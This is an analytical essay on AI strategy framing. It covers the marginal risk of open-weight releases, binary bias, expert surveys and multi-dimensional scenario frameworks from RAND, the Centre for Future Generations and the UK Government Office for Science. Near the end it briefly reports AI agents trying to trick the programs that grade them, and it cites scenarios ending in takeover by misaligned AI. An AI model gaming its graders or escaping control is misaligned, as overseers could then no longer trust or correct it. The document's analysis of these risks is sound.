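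A forecast from June 2026 shows the danger of relying on one measure. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one popular index and found that open-weight models would catch up with closed ones on about 3 December. He doubted the result because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed just under five months throughout. His doubt was justified, since on 3 December Raschka measured a gap of 93 days, although on a different index. More generally, Cloutier and colleagues caution that each test is designed for the models of a particular period, so a fixed set of tests can make the gap seem to close just because the best models have little left to gain on it.

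### What a release adds

The *marginal risk* of releasing an open model is the harm that the release adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Showing that someone could do harm with the model is therefore not enough to show that releasing it is dangerous. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and others, 2024) sets out a method for estimating marginal risk. As Basdevant and colleagues describe it, an analyst specifies the threat, then assesses the existing risk and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then gathers evidence of what the release would add and how hard the addition would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and his colleagues applied the method to studies of open models published by early 2024, they found that many lacked the evidence they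 needed.

A model that writes convincing fraudulent emails adds little risk if criminals can already write them and spam filters catch the model's emails just as well, but a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software might add a lot.

A simple formula shows why both the state of the competition and the impossibility of recalling a model matter. Suppose there is a probability p that a model has a dangerous ability nobody noticed before release, and that the ability causes harm H in each month that misusers have it. If the developer only hosts the model, it discovers the problem and withdraws the model after k months. If it publishes the weights, the harm continues, but after g months someone else would have published an equally capable model anyway. When g is longer than k, publishing the weights instead of hosting the model adds an expected harm of

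M = p × H × (g − k)

In an invented example, p is 5 per cent, H is 100 and k is one month. If nobody else would publish an equal model for two years, the release adds 0.05 × 100 × (24 − 1) = 115. If somebody else would publish one in three months, it adds 0.05 × 100 × (3 − 1) = 10. Releasing the same model, with the same hidden ability, is therefore over eleven times as risky in the first case.

On this reasoning, Ergo probably adds little general risk, because Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher and had been available for almost four weeks. But Moonshot says it reduced Kimi's hacking skills. If Ergo is better at hacking, it could add more risk there despite its lower overall score, and only a test of hacking skill would show whether it is better.

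Judging releases one at a time can understate their combined effect. If many companies are about to publish equally capable models, any single release makes almost no difference, but all of them together make a large one. A regulator who could restrain every company should therefore use a much longer g than any single company would. A regulator whose rules covered only American companies could not do this, because the best open-weight model is Chinese.

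The lag between closed and open models also gives defenders time to prepare, which the formula leaves out. If closed models reach a new level of hacking skill six months before open ones, defenders have six months to use the closed models to find and repair flaws. This head start helps only if they make the repairs. It would disappear if an open-weight model reached a new level first, so the case for withholding weights is strongest for the leading developer.

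### Openness and the four tests

A model can have some of the properties people expect from "open" models without having the others, so the label does badly on the bundling test. Customers can use Ergo's weights to run it privately, but they can't examine its training data, and those that are large hosting firms can't compete freely with Amazon. A study showing that public weights help safety researchers therefore gives little evidence about the value of publishing data, and the danger of publishing weights is not a reason to withhold documentation.

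Whether more openness is good depends partly on what a company publishes. Publishing more documentation is good under most plausible conditions. Publishing weights can be good when equally capable models are already public and bad when the model has a dangerous new ability, and the same company may face both situations within a year.

Models also vary widely within each category. In Amazon's comparison, open-weight models score from 3.7 to 77.9 on DeepSWE, while the best open-weight and best closed models differ by less than three points. Closed models vary in access, with some available to anyone who pays and others only to the developer's staff. A rule for "open models" would cover both Kimi K3.1 Pro and a crop-disease model small enough to run on a farmer's phone.

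The choice between open and closed also omits some of the most useful options, which are not halfway points between the two. A developer can remove dangerous training data before publishing the weights, as Moonshot says it did, or keep the weights private and publish the data. A government could ask for tests of particular skills before any release.

Defenders of a simple line between open and closed models have a good argument when it comes to weights. A company can add documentation, loosen a licence or repair a hosted service later, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. So for a model that might have a new and very dangerous ability, whether to publish the weights is a yes-or-no question.

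## Why people reduce many questions to one

People reduce many questions to one even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Lobbyists promoted the race story, and short requests are easier to support than long ones, but research on individual judgement, voting and the opinions of AI specialists suggests several other reasons.

### Sorting evidence into two bins

In six studies with 1,851 participants, Fisher and Keil (*The Binary Bias*, 2018) found that people summarizing a range of evidence tend to sort it into two categories and compare the categories. For example, readers of conflicting scientific reports notice which side each report supports but misjudge how much weight to give its strength. People did the same when reading popular kinds of charts, and it affected their decisions about health, money and public policy.

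Suppose eight studies estimate how a rule would change the risk of an accident. Five find that it raises the risk by 1 percentage point, and three find that it lowers the risk by 3 points. The average estimate is a reduction of half a point, but someone who only counts the studies on each side would wrongly conclude that the rule is dangerous.

People sort items into two groups even when nobody has told them where the dividing line is. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information*, Fisher found that people infer a midpoint and then ignore how far each item is from it. Medical Xpress (2018), which carried the same announcement, adds that Fisher and Keil suspect the bias is a mental shortcut for handling a lot of information fairly efficiently.

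All six studies come from one pair of researchers, so the finding would be more secure if other teams replicated it. In debates about AI, binary bias could turn a scale of openness into a choice between "open" and "closed", but it does not explain why people put weights, licences and training data on one scale to begin with.

### One dimension in Congress

Politics better explains how unrelated issues end up on one axis. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed a method for placing members of the US Congress on a line using only their recorded votes. Roughly, a computer gives each member a position and each vote a dividing point, predicts that members on opposite sides of the point will vote differently, and adjusts the positions and dividing points until the predictions match the recorded votes as closely as possible.

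One dimension correctly classifies more than 80 per cent of the individual votes cast in the US Congress over about two centuries. A second usually adds only a few percentage points, though it mattered more in the mid-twentieth century, when civil rights divided the Democrats. Some of this accuracy is easy to achieve, because guessing that everyone votes with the majority would be right about two thirds of the time. Still, one axis predicts votes on taxes, guns and foreign policy well.

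A single line can predict people's positions on many issues even when the issues are not logically connected. In a legislature of nine members, for example, five might form a party. Two of the five want farm subsidies, two want harbours and one wants a university. None of them cares about the others' projects, but they agree to vote for them all. The other four members, whose districts would pay, vote against every project. Each bill passes 5 to 4 with the same people on each side, so a line with the five at one end and the four at the other predicts every vote. Yet wanting a farm subsidy is no reason to want a harbour. If the two harbour members had made a deal with the other four instead, a line would have fitted the votes just as well but bundled the issues differently.

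Party leaders who control the agenda can hide other dimensions of disagreement. Suppose that, in a legislature of nine, a bill to stop changing the clocks would split the majority party 3 to 2 and the minority 2 to 2. The majority's leaders never schedule it, so the disagreement never appears in the voting record. Even if they allowed that vote alongside nine party-line votes on their own projects, a single-axis model that predicted a party-line vote every time would still get 86 of the 90 individual votes right, or 96 per cent.

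Real legislators may also share an ideology, such as a general view of what governments should do. A good fit to their votes cannot distinguish an ideology from a lasting bargain, because both produce the same votes. Views about AI have the same ambiguity. Knowing that someone wants a pause may help predict their view of open weights, which is useful for finding allies. But evidence for a pause would not therefore be evidence against open weights, and the prediction could fail once the coalition changed.

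### How AI specialists' views group together

If connections between the underlying questions split any group into two camps on AI, we might expect that group to be specialists. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, about 10 per cent of those invited, and concluded that they cluster into two worldviews, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Those who expected future AIs to be tools without their own goals also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated.

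The evidence for exactly two clusters is weak. Field asked about nine statements but based the main diagram on the five with the strongest correlations, which makes neat camps more likely to appear. The diagram links two answers if their correlation is at least 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. About ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme, and their answers to several statements were far from everyone else's. Such a small, distinctive group can create correlations across a whole sample.

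Some answers also did not fit the two worldviews. Fifty-seven per cent believed that some AIs may have welfare that people should care about, and this belief barely correlated with the others. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both.

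A much larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), found a wide spread of worries among 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Their answers about the one thing that worried them most about AI fell into 51 categories. The largest, malicious use, covered 10.6 per cent of answers, and existential risk covered 3.4 per cent. Researchers who named something else may still take existential risk seriously, because each was asked for only one worry. The number of categories also depends on how finely the coders divided the answers.

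Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent, against 1 per cent of those who thought it was not inevitable). The researchers who wanted speed may not be the same ones who named those worries, but a single belief about the future was associated with two attitudes that a scale from "accelerate" to "worry" would put at opposite ends.

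O'Donovan and colleagues also summarize a 2025 study by Bao, Calice and Brossard, which grouped 2,352 AI scientists by their views of AI's risks and benefits and compared them with members of the public. The study used latent profile analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of people with similar patterns of answers.

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
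| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists doesn't fit well on a line from "for AI" to "against AI". Its members would fall in the middle, alongside people who are indifferent, even though the two groups have almost opposite views. The relative sizes of these groups may be out of date, since *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) covered much the same subject before ChatGPT came out.

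The most recent of these surveys, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked experts to set priorities. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously in several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds, so they can change their minds. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 finished.

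When the experts chose their top three concerns from 24 risks, only 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice, while 23.5 per cent chose power centralization and 22.1 per cent chose disinformation. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5 per cent. The experts can't have been split into two equal camps that each agreed on their three worst risks, because every risk on either camp's list would then have got at least 50 per cent. Looser camps are still possible, and other researchers could look for them in the data Saeri and colleagues published.

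In a separate rating, experts in each risk gave dangerous capabilities an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 and power centralization 3.47. The closeness of these ratings matters because choosing between one AGI project and several may mean trading one danger against the other. But the averages hide sharp disagreement over how likely a catastrophe is. The panel may also have been more worried than other experts, because some of its members nominated themselves.

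Surveys of opinions rarely show why people hold them. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the reasons in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break each guest's argument into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values, and then find where optimists and pessimists diverged. A version revised in 2026 includes interviews up to March of that year.

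The optimists and pessimists contradicted each other in 82 per cent of argument pairs about existential risk, but in only 37 per cent of those about jobs and 26 per cent about human relationships. Nearly half of the basic disagreements about jobs were over forecasts, compared with about a quarter of those about existential risk. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in the debate about relationships, though the sample was too small to be sure. Podcast guests are not typical specialists, and language models made most of the classifications. But the results suggest that "optimist" and "pessimist" are poor labels for a person's views on AI as a whole.

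Settling one question sometimes settles several others. Koçak and colleagues compared the views of the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy and found that four of their disagreements followed from a more basic one about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. If the two men agreed about that, those four disagreements would disappear, but they would still disagree about whether failures would be recoverable.

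### One belief and several recommendations

An exercise at RAND shows how a single belief can shape advice on several questions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of a scenario from the "Day After AGI" series. Participants first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then an American company said it had already built what it considered AGI, and asked the government for support.

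Participants had to judge whether to speed up American development, risk a crisis with China, and bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage advised a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing those procedures. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but destabilize relations with China. Those who stressed safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

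A large first-mover advantage is relevant to all of these decisions but settles none of them. Whether to support the company depends on whether money would speed it up and whether its claim is true. Whether to risk a crisis depends on how China would respond. The belief could even favour an agreement, since two countries that each fear coming second could both gain from one they can verify. Someone who stresses safety could also want to bypass normal procedures, for example to stop a dangerous training run within days.

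The exercise cannot show how much the belief itself caused. Girven reports for RAND that 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios took more than 1,400 player hours, which is about 13 people per run, or perhaps 80 for the six runs of this scenario. Participants play members of the National Security Council's top committee, according to a companion RAND report, so their advice may reflect what they think such officials would say. All six runs also began with a Chinese programme to reach AGI, which may have encouraged participants to think in terms of a race.

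### An experiment that would test the framing

None of these studies tests whether presenting AI strategy on one axis changes people's judgements. Field came closest to an experiment on AI opinions by giving each respondent one of four short texts at random. Their views hardly changed, but only 87 people got past that part of the survey, about 22 per text. The texts also made different arguments, whereas a test of framing has to present the same facts in different ways.

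The hypothetical choice between one AGI project and several would suit such a test because it has a best answer. At even odds, securing strong checks first and merging the projects only if that succeeds is better than committing to either option from the start. Researchers could give the values and odds to three randomly assigned groups. One group would see them on a line from "centralized" to "distributed", another would see them under separate headings for builders, oversight and timing, and a third would see them as plain text. Participants would then describe the best plan in their own words, since a list of options would reveal the conditional plan.

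Next, the researchers would raise the chance of strong checks on the single project to 80 per cent and ask again. This would put one project ahead of several, so anyone who had chosen several and ignored the conditional plan should switch. Finally, participants would rate real policies, such as outside audits, chip controls and open weights. If the line makes people treat separate questions as one, the first group's ratings should correlate more strongly than the others'.

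The experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 40 per cent in the share who find the conditional plan. Members of the public would be the easiest to recruit, but legislative staff and AI policy specialists would provide better evidence about real decisions. The plain-text group is essential for testing whether the line causes the fall. If that group did as badly as the group that saw the line, and only the group with separate headings did better, the line would not be the cause, and the finding would be that people need help to keep several questions apart.

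## Strategy frameworks with several dimensions

An analyst who suspects that one axis hides several questions can list the possible answers to each question and ask what to do under each combination. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the government, did this for American AI strategy in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. In the article, which Kritik Bakış reposted as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argue that people who seem to disagree about policy often just expect different futures.

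Their framework has three questions:

- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or level off for a long time with systems that are excellent at some tasks and poor at others?
- When one developer makes a breakthrough, can rivals easily catch up?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or concentrating on using and copying what others invent?

Three questions with two possible answers each give eight possible worlds. The table shows Sullivan and Feldman's advice for each world on three policies: a national mobilization to build advanced AI, export controls against China, and restraint in developing frontier models. A dash means they give no specific advice on that policy for that world.

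| World | Mobilization | Export controls | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Superintelligence, hard to catch up, China racing | Perhaps a second Manhattan Project | As tight as the government can enforce | A joint agreement is plausible but fragile |
| 2. Superintelligence, hard to catch up, China not racing | Probably unnecessary | – | The United States can slow down alone |
| 3. Superintelligence, easy to catch up, China racing | High research spending, but little value in a single national champion | Depends on why catching up is easy | A joint agreement is hard to enforce but perhaps more achievable |
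| 4. Superintelligence, easy to catch up, China not racing | Weaker case for a major push | – | Holding back is more attractive, but risky |
| 5. No superintelligence, hard to catch up, China racing | Long-term industrial policy, without emergency spending | Valuable if they do not hinder sales abroad | – |
| 6. No superintelligence, hard to catch up, China not racing | – | – | – |
| 7. No superintelligence, easy to catch up, China racing | Innovate at least as fast as China and spread American systems | Less useful, and possibly harmful | – |
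| 8. No superintelligence, easy to catch up, China not racing | Weaker case for public spending | – | – |

Changing the answer to one question can reverse the advice on mobilization. Worlds 1 and 2 differ only in what China does, but a second Manhattan Project makes sense in world 1 but not in world 2. Worlds 1 and 3 differ only in how easy it is to catch up, yet in world 3 a national champion adds little security because rivals would soon copy whatever it built. Even in world 1, Sullivan and Feldman leave open whether the government should merge the leading laboratories or keep them competing.

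Export control policy changes even more from world to world. In world 1 the government would tighten controls at every layer of the chip supply chain. In world 7 China could get around them by quickly reproducing American technology, and the controls might stop American companies from spreading their systems abroad. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that the United States might do better there to publish or widely license safe versions of key systems. In world 3 the value of chip controls depends on why catching up is easy. They are almost useless if China makes good chips of its own, but they still slow it down if it relies on stolen or distilled models.

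The form restraint takes depends on whether China is racing. If it is, the United States and China would have to slow down together; otherwise, the United States could slow down alone. World 4 is a difficult case because China might be racing in secret.

Sullivan and Feldman discuss export controls only in the worlds where China is racing, and restraint only in those where superintelligence is possible. Both omissions are questionable. They expect China to start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence in world 2, and controls would then work better if they were already in place. A country might also want to slow AI down without expecting superintelligence, for instance to give workers or regulators time to adapt, as Leicht suggests.

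### From eight worlds to one decision

Because a government cannot follow eight sets of advice at once, Sullivan and Feldman tell policymakers to choose the world they think most likely as a base case and test each proposal against it. Policymakers should then look for ways to limit the damage in the most dangerous worlds, and identify which policies work in several worlds, which can be reversed, and which would do harm if the base case proved wrong. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the odds of each world had changed.

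The hedging matters more than the base case. If one answer to each of the three questions has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and the answers are independent, the most likely combination of answers has a probability of 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. A government that planned only for this base case would have the wrong plan nearly four times in five.

Sullivan and Feldman expect computing power, basic research, skilled people, energy and alliances to matter in most worlds, though not equally, so policies that support them hardly need a matrix. The matrix is more useful for a policy that is good in one world and bad in another. A small example with invented values shows how much it helps to know which world we are in.

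| | China races | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| The United States mobilizes | 55 | 75 |
| It does not mobilize | 40 | 80 |

If China is equally likely to race or not, mobilizing scores 65 on average and not mobilizing scores 60. A government that knew in advance whether China was racing would mobilize only if it was, and would average (55 + 80)/2 = 67.5, which is 2.5 points more than it would get by always mobilizing. If mobilizing were better in both columns, knowing whether China was racing would not improve this decision, and the question could be dropped.

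But mobilizing might itself cause China to race. If it raised the chance of that from 50 to 80 per cent, the average for mobilizing would fall to 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 75 = 59, below the 60 for not mobilizing. Not mobilizing becomes the better choice once the chance passes 75 per cent, even with the same values in the table. Sullivan and Feldman recognize that American policy can shape which world emerges, "at least on the margins". If they are right, a planner cannot pick a base case first and then test policies against it, because each policy needs its own set of probabilities.

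### How morphological analysis works

Eight cases are few enough to write out. Analysts with more questions often use *morphological analysis*, in which they list the parameters that matter and the possible states of each, then strike out inconsistent combinations. The remaining combinations are the futures worth studying.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used this method to prepare the five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). The team began with 25 parameters and kept nine, dropping those that were mainly causes or effects of others. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

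Each remaining parameter is a true-or-false statement. "Automated AI R&D" is true if AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast. "Multilateral AI Safety Agreement" is true if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, adopt a binding framework restricting the most dangerous AI development. The other seven concern useful agents, alignment, safeguards against misuse, open-weight models, the American lead over China, whether one developer is far ahead, and whether the two governments have launched huge rival projects.

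Nine such parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. To reduce them, the team looked for pairs and triplets of states that did not belong together. The Centre for Future Generations describes four exclusions:

- **An arms race without automated AI research.** The team thought governments would not compete so hard without the rapid gains that automation brings.
- **Neither automated research nor a reliable method of alignment.** Misalignment matters less if AI remains fairly weak.
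- **One developer at least a year ahead of all others, an American lead over China of less than a year, and no international agreement.** The team considered the two leads incompatible.
- **Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse.** The team found this plausible but less relevant to policy.

The third exclusion is less logical than it looks. If a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone, one developer would have a clear lead and the American lead would be less than a year. The rule therefore removes a future that many people in Washington fear. The fourth exclusion removes a future because that future needs less attention from governments, not because it is inconsistent. That is reasonable in a planning exercise, but a reader who sees only the futures with misuse could wrongly conclude that powerful open models always lead to misuse.

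These rules still leave 210 futures. Automated research, alignment and rivalry have 5 permitted combinations out of 8, the two leads and the agreement have 7 out of 8, open models and misuse have 3 out of 4, and useful agents can be true or false, which gives 5 × 7 × 3 × 2. The team reduced these to about ten by grouping futures that seemed similar and choosing those it considered most important. Most of the final selection therefore came from judgement, as the Centre acknowledges. Comments from outside experts changed it further. For example, the team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, and it added an ending with a long rivalry.

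| Scenario | Main development | Two possible endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits and settles into narrow uses | Widely shared benefits, or a wave of attacks using open models |
| Big AI | A few companies' agents transform work | Rapid growth, or companies too powerful for governments to challenge |
| Diplomacy | A serious incident slows development | Steady progress under control, or a pause that gives way to competition |
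| Arms Race | State-backed projects compete | A war that begins with an invasion of Taiwan, or a lasting rivalry |
| Take-off | AI automates its own development | Prosperity with less human control, or a takeover by misaligned AI |

Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents its scenarios on two axes, fast versus gradual progress and centralized versus decentralized development. This makes the scenarios easier to remember, but it hides some of the most important differences. Both endings of the Plateau scenario are classed as gradual and decentralized, although in one people get used to helpful AI and in the other ransomware disables shops and local governments.

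### What each extra question costs

The number of cases is the product of the numbers of answers. If question *i* has nᵢ answers, then

N = n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ

Three questions with two answers each make 8 cases, while seven questions with three answers each make 3⁷ = 2,187. At ten minutes per case, an analyst would need 80 minutes for the first set and about nine working weeks for the second. *Scenario mapping advanced AI risk* proposes 13 dimensions with 43 conditions in total. If the conditions were spread as evenly as possible across the dimensions, there would be 4⁴ × 3⁹, or about 5 million, combinations.

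Morphological analysis makes large numbers of possible futures manageable because the analyst checks pairs of answers instead of whole futures. Seven questions with three answers each form 21 pairs of questions, and each of those has 9 pairs of answers, for 189 checks in all. Each inconsistent pair of answers rules out up to 243 futures. Checking pairs is also easier than imagining a complete world, though it can miss contradictions that appear only when three or more answers combine.

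Adding questions also makes any particular future less likely. If the most likely answer to each of seven independent questions has a 50 per cent chance, the most likely future has a probability below 1 per cent. That is why teams that use many parameters usually choose a few contrasting futures instead of a base case.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (UK Government Office for Science, 2026) describes a similar reduction. In 2023, the Office's team combined five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, to produce 32 combinations. Consistency checks left 13, and experts chose five of those by vote. The updated version of June 2026 has six uncertainties: capability, model distribution and access, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. Each is scored from 1 to 5, which gives 15,625 (5⁶) possible sets of scores. The report describes five of them.

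The sixth uncertainty, the effect on jobs, is separate because reviewers objected to the first version, which had treated it as part of adoption. AI can spread widely while mostly helping workers, or spread less widely and replace many of them. The extra dimensions also distinguish Slow Burn from Open Frontier, two scenarios that both score 1 for capability and would look the same in a forecast of capability alone. In Slow Burn, security measures contain most of the harm. In Open Frontier, open-weight models nearly match closed ones, attackers generally outpace defenders, and misuse is widespread.

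### Problems, goals and constraints at RAND

The eight worlds and the scenarios vary what the future is like. RAND researchers have also varied the dangers a strategy should address and the goals it should pursue. Much of this work comes from an initiative RAND launched in December 2023. According to Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the initiative treats AGI as a credible possibility whose timing and effects are uncertain.

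*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre and Predd, February 2025) lists five dangers: a sudden decisive weapon, a broader shift in the balance of power, help for non-experts who want weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act as independent agents, and instability between states. Planners can check any strategy against all five without first deciding which is most likely. They can also see where reducing one danger may worsen another. A country that rushes to build a decisive weapon before its rival, for example, may address the first danger but increase instability between states.

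In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) argue that the July 2025 AI Action Plan covers steps to keep American advantages in AI, but that the country also needs a strategy for the wider transformation AI will cause. They offer six archetypal strategies. A summary written by ChatGPT, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era* from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, lists them as technological leadership, rapid adoption at home, a central place in global AI networks, domestic safety, benefits for Americans, and benefits for the world.

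These are different ideas of success. Sullivan and Feldman define success from the start as security, broad prosperity, democratic values and advantages over China, and their eight worlds differ only in conditions. Two officials who agreed that they were in world 5 could still disagree about chips if one wanted technological leadership and the other wanted a central place in global networks. The November 2026 chip rule shows the tension between these goals, because its limits on Chinese access to chips also make chips harder to sell in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil.

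Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, identify two conditions that any good outcome needs, each of which depends on the other. People must be able to live alongside AI while keeping meaningful control over their lives, and the international order must be stable enough for countries to build a world where that is possible. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation at Fudan University, highlights the argument that the United States and China both want to avoid futures in which they can no longer determine their own course.

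The shared interest in keeping self-determination is real, but it does not settle much by itself. An American hawk might agree with it and conclude that the surest way to keep self-determination is to build superintelligence first, while a supporter of a pause might conclude that nobody should build it yet. The shared interest helps mainly by ruling out goals such as permanent domination of the other country, which would leave that country no reason to cooperate.

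Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy goes further and recommends specific preparations. They regard the all-out race as a serious security risk in its own right and draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The strategy aims to deter conflict by making the country hard to defeat, without disrupting its technological progress, and to leave its leaders as many options as possible. RAND researchers added in July 2026 that companies, cities and states can also build resilience, as they did for civil defence and after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

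Sullivan and Feldman also recommend resilience, but emphasize it most in world 3, where dangerous AI spreads quickly, whereas Frelinger and Mueller recommend it whatever course AI takes. Who is right depends on what a rival's AI could do in world 1. If a rival with superintelligence could overcome any defence within days, a country that had invested in resilience instead of speed would lose. If Fearon is right that even AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear force, the country could survive coming second and would have less reason to rush.

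In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests a related approach of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war. This proposal depends more on a rival's cooperation, because a country can strengthen its power grid whatever its rival does but cannot practise mutual restraint alone. The two proposals work well together if resilience makes a country less afraid that its rival will cheat.

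Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, objects to weighing every consideration on a single scale. Leaders have special duties to their own citizens, but also a duty to prevent grave harm to anyone. Cibralic argues that the risk of irreversible catastrophe should limit which strategies are permissible, and that leaders may favour their own country only within that limit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bold strategy is worth 80 to the country with a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe, a cautious one is worth 65 with a 1 per cent chance, and a catastrophe subtracts 300. On a single scale the bold strategy scores higher, at 80 − 12 = 68 against 65 − 3 = 62. A 2 per cent limit on the chance of catastrophe would rule out the bold strategy, however large its benefits.

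Such a limit prevents leaders from accepting a danger to everyone in exchange for a small national gain, but someone still has to set the limit and estimate the risks. If every available strategy exceeds the limit, it also gives no guidance, except perhaps to choose the least dangerous one. Many people who expect superintelligence soon think this is already the case.

### Missing questions and linked answers

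The most serious omission from the eight worlds is whether anyone can control a superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman discuss loss of control within several worlds, and say the matrix may need an axis from beneficial to dangerous superintelligence if superintelligence comes within reach. Waiting until then may be too late, because the case for a crash programme in world 1 depends on the winner being able to control what it builds, and a government needs an estimate of that before it starts. Adding the question now would create only four more cases, since it matters only in the four worlds with superintelligence.

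The other two frameworks include control from the start. The Government Office for Science uses a single security scale to cover both whether AI stays under human control and how much harm malicious people do with it. AI can be under human control and still be used for harm, because a system that obeys its user perfectly may be very useful to a criminal. The Centre for Future Generations separates the two, with one parameter for alignment and another for safeguards against misuse.

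None of the three frameworks has a separate dimension for who controls the people in charge of AI. The Centre asks whether one developer is far ahead, and the Government Office asks how concentrated development is among companies and countries. On both questions, a single developer constrained by strong courts and a free press would get the same answer as one that helps a president escape those constraints. For anyone who shares Forethought's worry about a coup, that difference may matter more than whether China is racing.

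The questions are also less independent than a grid suggests. Sullivan and Feldman say that China's decision to race depends partly on how fast it thinks AI is progressing and how hard it expects catching up to be. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence is possible and a 50 per cent chance overall that China races. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 25 per cent. But if China has an 80 per cent chance of racing when superintelligence is possible and a 20 per cent chance when it is not, the chance of both is 40 per cent. A planner who multiplied the separate estimates would therefore underestimate the chance of a race to superintelligence.

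The Government Office leaves British government action out of its scenarios so that departments can test their own plans against them. This is sensible for a country with limited influence over frontier AI, but it would work less well for the United States, whose export controls and investments help determine how far ahead its companies are and how China responds.

### The frameworks against events in 2026

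By December 2026, the outlook had changed most on the question about superintelligence. The upper half of the matrix assumes AI that can improve itself, and Amodei's September essay described this self-improvement as already under way. Progress could still level off later, but a government that had chosen one of worlds 5 to 8 as its base case in January had good reason to reconsider.

The question of how easily rivals can catch up turned out to combine several questions. Rivals came close to the frontier in general ability but lagged further in hacking, and China had far less compute than the United States. Sullivan and Feldman anticipated this when they wrote that a model may be easy to copy and the infrastructure behind it much harder. This axis fails the bundling test because a single answer of "easy" or "hard" cannot describe these differences.

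China's strategy also remained hard to classify, because its companies' ambitions went further than its government's published plans. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that panellists at a meeting in January urged similar caution. They said that the United States had to consider China when planning but should not treat the competition as a simple or symmetric race.

Plateau has proved the least accurate of the scenarios. In the version by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, progress has largely stalled by late 2026, companies lack the investment to train ever-larger models, and talk of an AI arms race has mostly faded. None of this happened. The scenario was right that AI systems would learn to trick the programs that grade them, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to do. One wrong scenario does not discredit the set, because the team wrote the scenarios to cover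 different possibilities and deliberately gave no probabilities. But without probabilities, nobody can score the set as a forecast, and a minister with a limited budget cannot tell from it how much to spend preparing for each scenario.

The British scenarios are harder to check this early. In the two with slow progress, the slowdown comes after 2028, so rapid progress in 2026 does not contradict them.

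Frameworks also take time to build. The Centre's work ran from August 2024 to April 2025, and the first British scenarios, developed in 2023, came out in April 2025. According to the Government Office for Science, the length of software tasks that leading models could complete with about a 50% success rate rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. At that rate, task length would grow about sixfold during an eight-month project. A short list of questions that officials can revise every month may therefore serve them better than a detailed set of scenarios revised every two or three years.

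### Whether governments use them

The best evidence that governments use such scenarios comes from Britain. The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used its earlier scenarios to test policies, and that there is regular demand for them. It produced the new set with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry, and wants the set to become a common starting point for long-term planning. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted a day of scenario planning in spring 2025 with CIGI, a Canadian research institute. The resulting CIGI report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to prepare immediately for the most challenging futures.

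The American evidence is weaker. Sullivan and Feldman want the National Security Council to test policy against their matrix, but they published it a year after Sullivan left office. RAND's exercises only simulate such a council.

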